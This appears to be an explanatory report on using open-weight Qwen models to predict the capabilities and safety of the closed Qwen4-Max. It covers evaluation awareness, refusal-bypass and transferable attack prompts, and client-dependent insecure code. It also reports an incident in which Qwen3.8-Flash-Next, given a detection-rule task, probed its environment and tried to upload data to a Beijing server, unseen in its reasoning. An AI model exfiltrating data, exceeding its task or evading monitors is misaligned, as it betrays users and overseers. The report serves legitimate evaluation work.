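In November, Qwen4-Max scored 43 on the Intelligence Index, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026). Neither this score nor the 25 given to Qwen4-35B-A3B can be compared with the August scores, because none of the nine tests used then remains in its original form. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score, and added two tests of professional work. In version 5, released on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved 60% of the index to tests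 with private questions or answers.

Scores can be compared only within a column of this table:

| Model | August | November and December |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | 20 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 47 | |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 34 (September snapshot) |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | | 25 |
| Qwen4-Max | | 43 |

The score of 34 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* and puts Qwen4-Max nine points ahead of its predecessor, not 15 behind. Differences of a point or two are too small to interpret, since Artificial Analysis also makes minor updates between versions. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* reports a score of 34 for Qwen3.8-27B on an intermediate version, so the same weights have scored 52, 34 and 20 within four months.

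The gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max grew from six points to 14. The harder tests probably account for most of the increase, though the extra training in the September snapshot may have contributed. The best open-weight model also went from three points behind the leader to 12 when version 5 of the index replaced version 4.3. A tester who used the August scores to extrapolate from the small Qwen model to the large one would have underestimated the large one on difficult work.

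### What Alibaba changed in Qwen4-Max

Qwen4-Max is about the same size as its predecessor, but Alibaba redesigned three parts of the network.

The first difference is in attention. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. Both models reduce this by using Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, which compresses everything read so far into a summary of fixed size. In Qwen3.8-Max, the remaining layers use ordinary attention with an added gate. In Qwen4-Max, they use Qwen Sparse Attention, in which a small indexer selects the blocks of text that seem relevant and the layer ignores the rest. If the indexer skips a block that matters, the model may miss a fact that ordinary attention would have found. Tests that hide an instruction deep in a long document therefore need to be repeated on a Qwen4 model.

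The second change is to the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Most models have one stream, but Qwen4-Max has four in parallel, with gates that control how much each layer reads from and writes to them. Deutscher explains that residual connections are shortcuts that reduce errors in training.

The third is a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, known as an N-gram embedding. When one of these sequences appears, the model's second layer fetches the numbers stored for it, which adds capacity with little extra computation. The table increases the model's total from 2.4 trillion to about 2.7 trillion parameters.

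Outsiders can study a small version of this design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has sparse attention, a gated residual and a 51-billion-parameter lookup table, according to Constantin. The research firm SemiAnalysis, citing the model card, reports that the table holds 20 million sequences of two or three tokens and that the residual has four branches. The model also has the same arrangement of experts as Qwen3.8-Max. If Flash-Next fails at something that Qwen3.8-27B does well, the new architecture may be the cause, but the two models also differ in size and training.

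### What bits per byte predict

Alibaba compared the two Max base models (the models after pre-training alone) in bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts real text. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes (one byte per plain English letter). A model that gave each byte of the text a 50% chance would score 1, and a lower score means better prediction. Counting bytes instead of tokens makes the comparison fair between models that split text into tokens differently.

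On text that tests knowledge, the figure fell 13%, from 0.560 for Qwen3.8-Max to 0.486 for Qwen4-Max. This was the largest fall among Alibaba's four subject areas, which ranged from 5% to 13%. It means that the probability the model assigns to a typical ten-letter string in this text rises from about 2.1% to 3.4%. Qwen4-Max achieved this with 25% fewer active parameters.

Unlike ordinary test scores, bits per byte don't depend on the wording of a question, the time limit or the agent software, and Alibaba measured them before post-training could affect the model. But it used its own collections of text, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement without Qwen4-Max's base weights.

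Bits per byte is a poor guide to how the finished model will score. In Alibaba's comparison, the Qwen4-Max base model predicted text better than Kimi K3.1 Pro in all four areas, with fewer bits per byte. But Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Qwen4-Max by 46 to 43 on the Intelligence Index and, according to scores Stan relays, by 67.2 to 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The chart's label suggests that Alibaba used the finished version of K3.1 Pro, which would make the text-prediction comparison somewhat unfair to Kimi, because post-training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

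Qwen4-Max's gains over its predecessor also vary far more than 5 to 13% would suggest. The last column converts each pair of scores to the 400-point scale, treating them as success rates:

| Test | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Offset in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work360 (office and professional work) | 47.7 | 52.7 | 34 |
| Intelligence Index | 34 | 43 | 66 |
| SuperCLUE agentic coding | 42.3 | 57.7 | 108 |
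| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 56.6 | 75.7 | 151 |
| SuperCLUE very long texts | 44.4 | 77.8 | 257 |
| SuperCLUE hallucination control | 33.1 | 73.6 | 301 |

The Work360 scores are Alibaba's own, as reported in 杨's *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (2026). SuperCLUE is a Chinese test suite, and its scores come from 凤凰网's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). The SuperCLUE and Intelligence Index rows use the September snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max, so they leave out any improvements Alibaba had made by then. Some of the tests are small. The agentic coding percentages are consistent with a set of 26 tasks, and if that is the size of the set, the whole gain comes from four tasks.

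Bits per byte is also an average over a lot of text, so a model can improve overall while getting worse at something rare. Attack code is presumably a tiny part of the text in Alibaba's comparison, so the average might not show any loss of hacking skill from removing attack data.

### Why small errors matter on long tasks

Small differences between siblings can become large ones when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at 98% of steps completes the task with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. One that succeeds at 95% of steps completes it about 21% of the time. For tasks of different lengths:

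| Steps | 98% per step | 95% per step | Offset in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 165 |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 176 |
| 30 | 55% | 21% | 257 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.6% | 564 |

The offset grows with the length of the task, so a tester who calibrates two siblings on short questions can underestimate the better model on long tasks. If the anchors had five steps and the restricted task had 30, the tester would predict that the better model completes the task 43% of the time, when the true figure is 55%. The anchors should therefore be about as long as the restricted tasks.

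The calculation assumes that every mistake is fatal, which is often wrong. An agent that runs its code and gets an error can try again. A model that makes mistakes on 5% of steps but fixes three out of five of them has fatal errors on 2% of steps, so it completes the 30-step task as often as a model that makes mistakes on 2% and fixes none. Training a model to notice and fix its mistakes may therefore help on long tasks as much as making it more accurate.

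The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Qwen3.8-Max took 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA, a test of work tasks, where Qwen3.7-Max took 14. Its rating was 468 Elo points higher, which under the usual Elo formula means it would win about 94% of direct comparisons with the older model. The simple calculation would have been misleading here. At 98% per step with no repairs, it gives a fall in the chance of success from 75% to 27%. The extra steps evidently did more good than harm, perhaps because the model used many of them to check its work.

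A tester can get a better forecast by counting the mistakes in the open model's transcripts and how many of them it corrects. Running both models on a few long but harmless tasks would show whether the closed one makes fewer mistakes, corrects more of them, or both.

Time limits, like token limits, can distort the comparison. On SuperCLUE's agentic coding test, the September snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max ran out of time on 69% of tasks, while Qwen4-Max finished them all. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max needs 24 to 35% fewer tokens on Work360, depending on the effort setting, and nearly half as many on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Cost per task on Work360 fell further, by 62%, because Alibaba also cut the price of cached input (text the service has recently processed) by 70%.

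### Propensities across sizes

Extrapolating across model sizes is riskier for propensities than for capabilities. A larger model will usually know more than a smaller one from the same family, but we have no similar reason to expect it to be more honest or to refuse more often. A trend in honesty or refusals across sizes may reflect only differences in post-training.

Hallucination, in which a model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer, is a useful example because it depends on both the model's knowledge and its tendency to guess. SuperCLUE's hallucination score rose by far more than its coding score between the September snapshot and Qwen4-Max. More knowledge would explain some of the improvement, but a model can also hallucinate less by declining to answer more often. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test reports accuracy and hallucination rate separately.

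Deception and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) can be split up in a similar way:

P(behaviour) = P(the model recognises the opportunity) × P(it acts on it, given that it does)

Recognising a test is mostly a capability and is likely to improve with size, whereas behaving differently in response is a propensity. Suppose a small model recognises 20% of tests and behaves differently in 10% of those, so that its behaviour changes in 2% of all tests. A larger sibling with the same propensity that recognised 80% of tests would change its behaviour in 8%. A clean result from the small model may therefore mean only that it didn't recognise the tests.

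Refusals can increase or decrease with model size. A small model may answer a dangerous request because it fails to detect the danger, or refuse a harmless one because it contains an alarming word. A larger model may make both errors less often, so the overall refusal rate could stay the same even though the two models refuse very different requests. Testers should therefore report refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

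Testers can check directly whether size affects a behaviour by running Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max privately with the same prompts. If the behaviour is rare in the small model and common in the large one, small Qwen4 models are probably a poor guide to Qwen4-Max. If it is equally common in both, size matters less, but the safety training that Alibaba says it added to Qwen4-Max could still make the result out of date. Two models are too few to fit a curve to, so the comparison is more useful for deciding which tests to run on the closed model.

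### Internal findings and fine-tuning

Researchers might find a direction in Qwen3.8-Max's residual stream that is active when the model gives a false answer. They couldn't apply that direction to Qwen4-Max, even if Alibaba released the weights, because the newer model has four residual streams and learned its own way of representing information. Findings about individual experts don't transfer either, because expert 37 in one model has no special connection with expert 37 in the other.

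A more general finding could still hold. If false answers leave a detectable pattern in Qwen3.8-Max, they may also leave a detectable pattern in Qwen4-Max, even if it is a different one. Researchers can test this by training a new detector on each of several open models, including Qwen3.8-27B, Flash-Next and Qwen4-35B-A3B. A method that works across old and new designs and several sizes is more likely to work on Qwen4-Max. If the method fails on Flash-Next, it may depend on something specific to the older architecture.

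Fine-tuning results have similar limits. The parameters that LoRA adds fit only a network with layers of the same shape. A set trained on the August version of Qwen3.8-Max would probably fit the September snapshot but wouldn't fit Qwen4-Max. The training examples and the research question can still be reused. If a few hundred examples remove the refusals of every open Qwen model, old and new, Qwen4-Max's refusals are probably easy to remove too. The number of examples needed is less likely to be the same, because it can depend on size, architecture and how thoroughly the developer trained the refusals.

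Attack prompts are the easiest of these results to check, because a tester can send the prompts found with the open model's gradients to the closed model. A successful attack is direct evidence about Qwen4-Max, however similar the two models are, but a failed one is less informative because the prompt may have been fitted too closely to the older model's weights. Searching for prompts that work on several open models at once, including one with the Qwen4 architecture, should make an attack on the closed model more likely to work.

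## Differences in post-training

Two models can have the same architecture, size and pre-training and still differ in what they can do, what they refuse and how they behave when working on their own. Such differences can appear quickly. About four weeks after publishing the August weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba added the snapshot Qwen3.8-Max-0902 to its service. According to 财联社's *阿里更新旗舰模型Qwen3.8-Max* (2026), the company had given the model targeted post-training in coding and professional office work.

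### How post-training changes a model

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning in practice environments. In *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, Сизов (2026) compares these environments to flight simulators and says that companies like Alibaba use thousands of them. In one, the model might get a folder of faulty code, and a program then checks whether the model has fixed the fault. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

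One method, RLOO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

weight of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the other attempts

Suppose a model tries a task four times and succeeds once, for a reward of 1. The successful attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0 = 1, and each failure gets 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The positive weight applies to every token in the successful attempt, including tokens that didn't contribute to the success. If the model happened to save a backup during that attempt, it becomes slightly more likely to save backups in future.

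If all four attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do some of the time. The gains tend to be largest on tasks that resemble the practice environments, so a developer can improve one skill a lot while barely changing another.

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reproduces Alibaba's post-training chart for Qwen3.8-Max, in which the model's score rises from 0.474 to 0.725. *Qwen3.8-Max*, a post on noze's company blog, points out that the score peaked at around 4,000 training environments and then declined. Alibaba could have released a noticeably better or worse model from the same pre-trained weights, depending on where it stopped post-training.

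Post-training can also raise a score without adding much skill. AICrier's *Qwen3.8 Coder390 Tames Runaway Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.8-27B that a Hugging Face user trained further with worked examples and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. It solved 90 of 100 coding problems, up from 83. The number of answers cut off at about 94,000 tokens fell from 13 to three, so the whole gain could have come from finishing more answers. The test was small and the figures are the developer's own, but they illustrate why a tester should count unfinished answers before concluding that a developer's closed model is more skilled than its open one.

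### The September snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max

TechNode reports that the snapshot's rating on CodeArena, a leaderboard for building web pages, rose by 22 points to 1,691. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 22-point lead wins about 53% of direct comparisons, so a tester who looked only at CodeArena might conclude that the model had hardly changed.

Scores reported for three agent benchmarks suggest otherwise. The August scores in the table come from Qwen's model card. The last column gives the snapshot's score on a restricted test as predicted from each odds ratio, assuming the August download solves 30% of that test.

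| Benchmark | August | September | Odds ratio | Offset in points | Prediction from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation-Bench (automating work) | 27.3 | 50.8 | 2.75 | 176 | 54% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 56.6 | 69.3 | 1.73 | 95 | 43% |
| Toolathlon Verified (tool use) | 72.5 | 73.3 | 1.04 | 7 | 31% |

A tester who used Automation-Bench as the anchor would predict that the snapshot solves more than half of the restricted test, while one who used Toolathlon would predict almost no improvement. Both benchmarks are reasonable anchors for a test of office work. Averaging the three offsets gives a prediction of 42%, which would be about right if the restricted test's offset were close to DeepSWE's, but more than ten percentage points off if it were close to either of the others.

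Chance probably doesn't explain the whole spread. Even if each benchmark had only 100 independent tasks, the difference between the offsets on Automation-Bench and Toolathlon would be about 2.2 standard errors. If Alibaba used different agent software or time limits in September, that could explain some of the spread.

The three offsets have a standard deviation of about 84 points, versus about 95 for the eight benchmarks used to compare Qwen3.7-Max with Qwen3.8-Max. Three benchmarks are too few for a precise estimate, but an extra month of post-training seems to have changed skills about as unevenly as the move from one generation to the next.

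A tester could not have picked the right anchor from Alibaba's description of the update either. Van Weelie reports Alibaba's claim that the snapshot coordinates several tools better, but the Toolathlon score rose by less than a point. Unless the tester has anchors that closely resemble the restricted test, the prediction for a 30% score should be a range at least as wide as 31 to 54%.

### Attack skills in Qwen4-Max

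In all three of these comparisons, the open model's results understated the hosted model's. With Qwen4-Max, the open model's results could instead overstate the hosted model's, because Alibaba says it removed attack data from the hosted model's training and kept only defensive data. According to Stan, the company also says it added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

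Suppose Qwen3.8-Max solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks. Qwen4-Max is 151 points ahead of it on DeepSWE, so a tester who applies that offset would predict that Qwen4-Max solves 51%. But if Qwen4-Max had half the older model's odds of success because of the missing attack data, it would solve only 18%. The prediction would be almost three times the actual rate, and even the open model's 30% would be an overestimate.

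The effect may not be that large. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and Alibaba kept the data that teaches this. An attacker then has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, which is partly ordinary programming, and Qwen4-Max is better at programming than its predecessor. The model may also have learned about attacks from general text during pre-training.

Moonshot's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggest caution in assuming that a model will be weaker at hacking than its predecessor because material about cyberattacks was removed from its training. On the company's test of exploiting software flaws, the released model scored about 140 points below a version trained with that material, but 373 points above the earlier Kimi K3.

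Alibaba's statement describes what went into the training. To find out what effect it had, a tester can give both models two sets of harmless practice tasks, one on exploiting flaws and one on fixing them, and calculate a separate offset for each. In this invented example, each set has 200 tasks:

| Tasks | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Offset in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws | 50% | 70% | 147 |
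| Exploiting flaws | 30% | 35% | 40 |

The newer model is better on both sets of tasks, but its lead is 107 points smaller on exploitation, which would fit Alibaba's account. Comparing the two leads accounts for general improvement, which affects both sets. The standard error of the difference is about 52 points, so the result would be suggestive, and a tester would want more tasks before relying on it.

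The tester also has to read the failed attempts. Qwen4-Max might score badly on exploitation because it declines the tasks or because a filter on Alibaba's service blocks them. In either case, the low score would be weak evidence that removing the data had reduced the model's skill.

### Refusals learned in training

Safety training on weapons mainly affects whether a model agrees to help. The model may still know the answer, which someone could obtain by getting round the refusal. Testers should therefore measure compliance and skill separately:

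P(harmful help) = P(model complies) × P(it succeeds, given that it complies)

Suppose a closed model is more capable than its open sibling but has had more safety training:

| | Complies | Succeeds if it complies | Gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, plain requests | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Closed model, plain requests | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Open model, refusals bypassed | 90% | 30% | 27% |
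| Closed model, refusals bypassed | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Results from the open model overstate the closed model's danger by more than a factor of two on plain requests, but understate it once someone has bypassed the refusals. If a tester reported only the 24%, readers couldn't tell whether to adjust it up or down for the closed model.

Studying the open model's refusals can help because developers don't always fix known weaknesses. Pelrine reports in *Security Stress Test* that a published method of bypassing the safeguards of DeepSeek V4-Pro's predecessor also worked unchanged on V4-Pro, so a test of the older model would have correctly predicted that weakness in the newer one. The same could be true of Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, but Alibaba says it has done safety training between the two, so the tester has to try the closed model before claiming that it shares a weakness with the open one.

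If a prompt that bypasses Qwen3.8-Max's refusals fails on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba may have strengthened the newer model's refusals in general or only trained it to recognise that prompt.

A developer can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Coding practice that rewards a model only for finishing tasks could make it more willing to carry out dangerous ones, unless other training rewards it for declining. None of the improvements Alibaba listed for the September snapshot concerned refusals, but a tester who has measured refusals on the August download should still repeat at least some of the prompts on the snapshot.

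### An attempted upload by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

The tendencies that most worry safety testers may be rare, and developers may have trained them unknowingly. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing.

*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere was running the model on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do security analysts' work, and had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs were installed, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud server.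 Cohere's isolated environment blocked the request.

When Cohere repeated the task, the model wrote a correct rule. The company saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, but calculated that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 such calls in that time.

Cohere looked for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of one of its own commands and having it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23 to 36% of these completions, the model tried to reach an internal address where cloud machines get temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%.

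These percentages are much higher than one in 100,000 because they answer a different question:

P(upload) = P(model starts a network command) × P(it completes the command as an upload)

Cohere's follow-up measured how the model finishes a command that someone else has started, not how often it would start one itself. The jump from 4% to 92% also shows how strongly a few supplied characters can steer the result. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that critics made a similar objection, and that Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without any such help.

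Cornelißen reports other problems with the evidence. Cohere published only one transcript of the behaviour, and it stops before the result of the upload. The 64 addresses the model produced in the follow-up included placeholders and Amazon and Microsoft servers as well as Alibaba servers. When the technology site VentureBeat looked for the Beijing storage location, it didn't exist, although it might have existed at the time of the test. Nobody had run the same test on models from other developers, so it is unclear whether the behaviour is specific to Qwen. Cohere also sells competing models to governments and used the same post to call for rules on where models come from.

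Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Сизов reports that several researchers quickly settled on training as the explanation. If Alibaba's practice environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere, just as it might learn to save backups. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said the company had seen its own models pick up strange habits in training and that intent is very hard to judge.

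According to Cornelißen, Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) also included no comment from the company.

For Qwen4-Max, the practice environments it trained in matter more than its architecture. Flash-Next previewed the Qwen4 architecture, but sparse attention and a lookup table don't make a model prefer one company's servers. If that preference came from reinforcement learning, any Qwen model trained in the same environments might have it, including Qwen3.8-Max, which has an older architecture. Nick Frosst, another co-founder of Cohere, warned that Qwen models in general may try to contact servers in China, but Cohere gave a rate only for Flash-Next.

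Open models could narrow the question down. Cohere has published the transcript and its test script, so another laboratory with the weights could calculate how likely Flash-Next was to begin that exact upload command at that point, without supplying any of the command. It could then give the same transcript to Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen4-35B-A3B and a few open models from other developers. If the Qwen models favoured Alibaba's servers and the others didn't, the closed Qwen4-Max would be more likely to have the same habit. If only Flash-Next favoured them, there would be less reason to expect it.

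To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 calls, someone testing Qwen4-Max directly would need about 300,000 calls. At 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call, that would cost about $3,600 at Alibaba's list prices. An organisation could afford this, but if none of the calls led to an upload, the tester would know only that Qwen4-Max's rate on those tasks is probably below one in 100,000. Flash-Next's rate could also be below that, so the tester couldn't conclude that Qwen4-Max was safer.

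Whichever model they use, testers should log the commands it issues and run it with outside connections blocked. Flash-Next's reasoning contained no warning of the upload, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

### Code written for different clients

Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models, reported a more measurable tendency on 21 October. anoni.net's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) summarises the study. Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open coding model, to write the same web service with user accounts and storage for private text. Hirundo changed only the sentence in the system prompt that named the client.

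Hirundo then ran standard attacks on the finished applications and counted each one as exploitable if any attack worked. It could exploit 70% of those written for a US defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Nearly half the applications for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third of those for a neutral client. In separate runs where the prompts also included security instructions, 74% of the applications for the US contractor were exploitable, against 59% for the neutral client. According to Hirundo's statistical tests, none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance.

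Hirundo chose this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the gap on a typical task is probably smaller. It also chose the US and Hong Kong clients as extreme cases. The company says it can't tell whether anyone created the gap deliberately.

Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result because its business includes fixing models and it released a modified version of this one. By 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

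Hirundo gave the model extra training meant to make it forget the unwanted behaviour. Afterwards, the three gaps were no longer significant, although another comparison still showed a gap between the US contractor and the neutral client. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model produced working applications and exploitable ones about as often as the original. Similarly, the company Interpretic AI removed most of the political censorship from Qwen3.8-27B by editing its weights. If outsiders can change a tendency while leaving most skills alone, so can Alibaba. Calibrating the skills of two Qwen models therefore won't reveal whether they share a tendency like this one.

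Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B is also a poor proxy for Qwen4-Max because it is much smaller and comes from an earlier generation. Hirundo's result does not justify saying that Qwen4-Max writes less secure code for American clients. Anyone can run the same experiment on Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service. A tester would need about 290 applications for each client to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 70% versus 59%. If each application took 10,000 output tokens, generating all 580 would cost about $26. The tester would then have to run and attack them.

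The open model is still useful for designing the experiment. Before sending anything to Alibaba, testers can use it to try many tasks and client descriptions, pick the most informative ones and write down their planned analysis. They should also include clients that differ in type but not in country. Hirundo interpreted the effect that remained after its modification as depending on the type of organisation, which is easy to mistake for an effect of nationality.

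### What fine-tuning the proxy can show

Fine-tuning the open model can uncover skills that refusals, stopping too early or a poor choice of strategy would otherwise hide. Testers should measure the gain on tasks that were not in the training set.

A large gain from a small amount of training suggests that the skill was mostly there already. With more training, the tester is more likely to have taught the model something new. To help tell which happened, the tester can record the score at several points during training, since a hidden skill will often appear early and then level off. The tester can also give a weaker model the same training. If the weaker model ends up with a similar score, the training examples probably supplied the skill.

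If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the skill, or the tester may have used too few examples or poor ones. Fine-tuning can also damage skills, so the tester should repeat some ordinary tasks to check that the model hasn't become worse overall.

The result of fine-tuning the open model is better evidence of what the closed model could become than of what it can do now, because Alibaba's customers use the closed model without this extra training. Alibaba made the hosted Qwen3.8-Max a much better agent in about a month, and Moonshot greatly improved Kimi's hacking ability in about three months. If modest fine-tuning greatly improves the open model at a dangerous task, a later snapshot of the closed model could improve just as suddenly, so evaluators should retest it on that task whenever the developer updates the service.

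Fine-tuning can also help testers estimate what people could get from the closed model by bypassing its refusals. A proxy that has stopped refusing gives a cleaner measure of skill than one that declines half the tasks. The tester can adjust that measure by the gap between the two models on harmless tasks that neither refuses, to predict how well the closed model would do if it complied. That prediction is doubtful for hacking, because Alibaba removed attack data from Qwen4-Max's training. Qwen4-35B-A3B may be a useful second proxy if Alibaba removed the same data from its training. If fine-tuning this small model on defensive tasks alone also made it much better at practice attacks, removing attack data would be a weak safeguard for Qwen4-Max, because its defensive training could have had the same effect.

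## Filters and other parts of the hosted service

The service layer around a hosted model can change a test result at every stage of a request, from the account check to the screening of the answer. Some parts make the service safer than the weights alone, and others make it more capable. A tester therefore has to know which part produced a result before assuming it holds for the other version.

### Accounts, regions and input filters

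The service first checks the user's API key. Moonshot runs separate platforms for different regions, and according to Moonshot AI's *Error codes*, a key from one platform fails on another. Alibaba also requires the key, region and web address to match, as Alibaba Cloud's *Error codes* explains. If testing software counts every failed request as a refusal, these errors make the hosted model look more cautious than it is. Filters could also differ between regions, so testers should record the region and keep each platform's results separate.

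Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* describes an input filter that automatically screens every request to Alibaba's Qwen service. The filter checks the system message and the earlier conversation as well as the new prompt, so it could block a harmless question at the end of a long conversation because of a sensitive phrase near the start.

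Alibaba also sells a guardrails service with adjustable categories, including political figures, political organisations and five religions. Customers can change most of the settings, except for certain "red-line" categories. Alibaba Cloud applies a stronger version to the Qwen-Max series than to other models, sometimes with a language model as an extra checker. On an account with this service, a hosted Max model and a smaller hosted Qwen model could refuse at different rates even if they would behave alike without it.

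DeepSeek's API has two levels of screening. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, customers get the default checks unless they turn on "basic risk control", which reviews both the input and the output. In its *Change Log* (2026), DeepSeek advises customers who serve the public to turn this on. A test at the default level therefore doesn't measure the protection users get from a product with basic risk control turned on.

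Without these filters, a local copy with the same weights will usually answer more requests than the service does.

### Hidden context, model names and settings

An app can give the model text that its users never see. DeepSeek lets API customers insert a line with the date, location, platform and language, the same kind of information its own chat app gives the model. Without that line, a local copy may answer differently from the app. A model given the date may warn that its information is old, and one given the user's location might be more careful about local politics. Testers can add the line to the local copy and vary one item at a time.

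The developer also chooses which checkpoint answers requests to the hosted service. In September 2025, DeepSeek switched the name deepseek-chat to V3.1-Terminus and, a week later, to V3.2-Exp. Customers didn't have to change their requests, so a tester who hadn't read the log could easily have missed both switches. On 17 October 2026, the company moved deepseek-flash to a newer version of V4.1-Flash, which scored 42.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 31.2. Anyone still judging the service by the older September weights would have underestimated it on command-line tasks.

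The app and the API can also run different checkpoints. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek released a version of V4-Flash with new post-training through its API but left the models in its app and on its website unchanged. A tester who compared the app with the API in early August could have mistaken a difference between checkpoints for the effect of a filter.

DeepSeek had announced that it would send all requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash from 14 September but, according to its log, decided to keep serving V4-Pro because users asked for it. Concordia AI's November assessment of V4-Pro therefore covered a model that API customers could still request.

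Each DeepSeek response includes a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced it. Testers should save this code and repeat some probes whenever it changes. They should also repeat some at regular intervals, because other parts of the service may change while the code stays the same.

Testers also need to match the local copy's settings to those the service uses. DeepSeek accepts a request for medium reasoning effort but treats it as high. Moonshot AI sets Kimi K3.1 Pro to maximum effort by default. A tester who runs the local copy at a lower effort than the service uses will make the service look more capable. When V4-Pro reasons, DeepSeek also fixes top-p, a sampling setting, at 0.95 if the request allows tool calls and at 1.0 otherwise.

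### Tools and limits

DeepSeek's app combines the model with web search and file reading, and in November the company opened these features to API customers. Developers' own results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest how much tools can add:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Offset in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 36.8 | 63.9 | 193 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 42.7 | 60.0 | 122 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.6 | 56.2 | 88 |

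For V4.1-Flash, tools tripled the odds of a correct answer, so a local test without tools could greatly understate what someone can do with the hosted service. Testers can connect the local copy to their own search engine, although it may find different pages from the developer's. Local tests can also understate what the hosted Qwen3.8-Max can do, because its longer default context can hold a set of documents that would overflow the download's default settings.

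Some limits make the hosted service less capable than the weights. Moonshot AI's *error reference* for its coding product, Kimi Code, includes an error for requests over 262,144 tokens. That is a quarter of what the Kimi K3 weights can handle, though the limit may depend on the model or plan. Alibaba Cloud returns an error when an agent repeats the same tool call over several rounds. A local copy of the model would keep running, and might either recover or waste the rest of its budget.

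DeepSeek's setting for output in JSON, a structured data format, can hide a refusal. When a customer turns it on, the service replaces any text that isn't JSON with spaces. If the model refuses in an ordinary sentence, the tester may receive what looks like an empty answer.

### Output filters and records

Alibaba's error messages often show whether the filter blocked the input or the output. In one of Alibaba Cloud's examples, a user asks Qwen-Plus for a plan to rob a bank and gets an output error. The request had passed the input filter, and the output filter blocked the model's response. The model may still have refused, because a filter can also flag a refusal that repeats sensitive words.

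*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a two-stage filter for DeepSeek's official service. The service checked each query against a keyword list, sent any flagged conversation to DeepSeek-V3, and used that model's review to decide whether to retract the conversation. If an app shows text as the model writes it, users may see an answer appear and then vanish. Testers should record the text as it arrives, since the final screen won't show that the model had answered.

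Some services also keep records. Qwen Cloud doesn't normally store prompts and answers after replying, but one of its interfaces keeps conversations for 30 days by default. Alibaba also looks for abuse of its platform, so a long series of sensitive probes could affect how it treats later requests from the same account. Repeating some harmless questions at the end would help detect this.

### Political censorship in the weights

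Political censorship can come from either the weights or the hosted service. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have barred public AI services in mainland China from generating content that incites subversion, among other things. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision specifically about publishing weights. Developers have an obvious legal reason to filter their services, but tests have found censorship in the downloadable weights as well.

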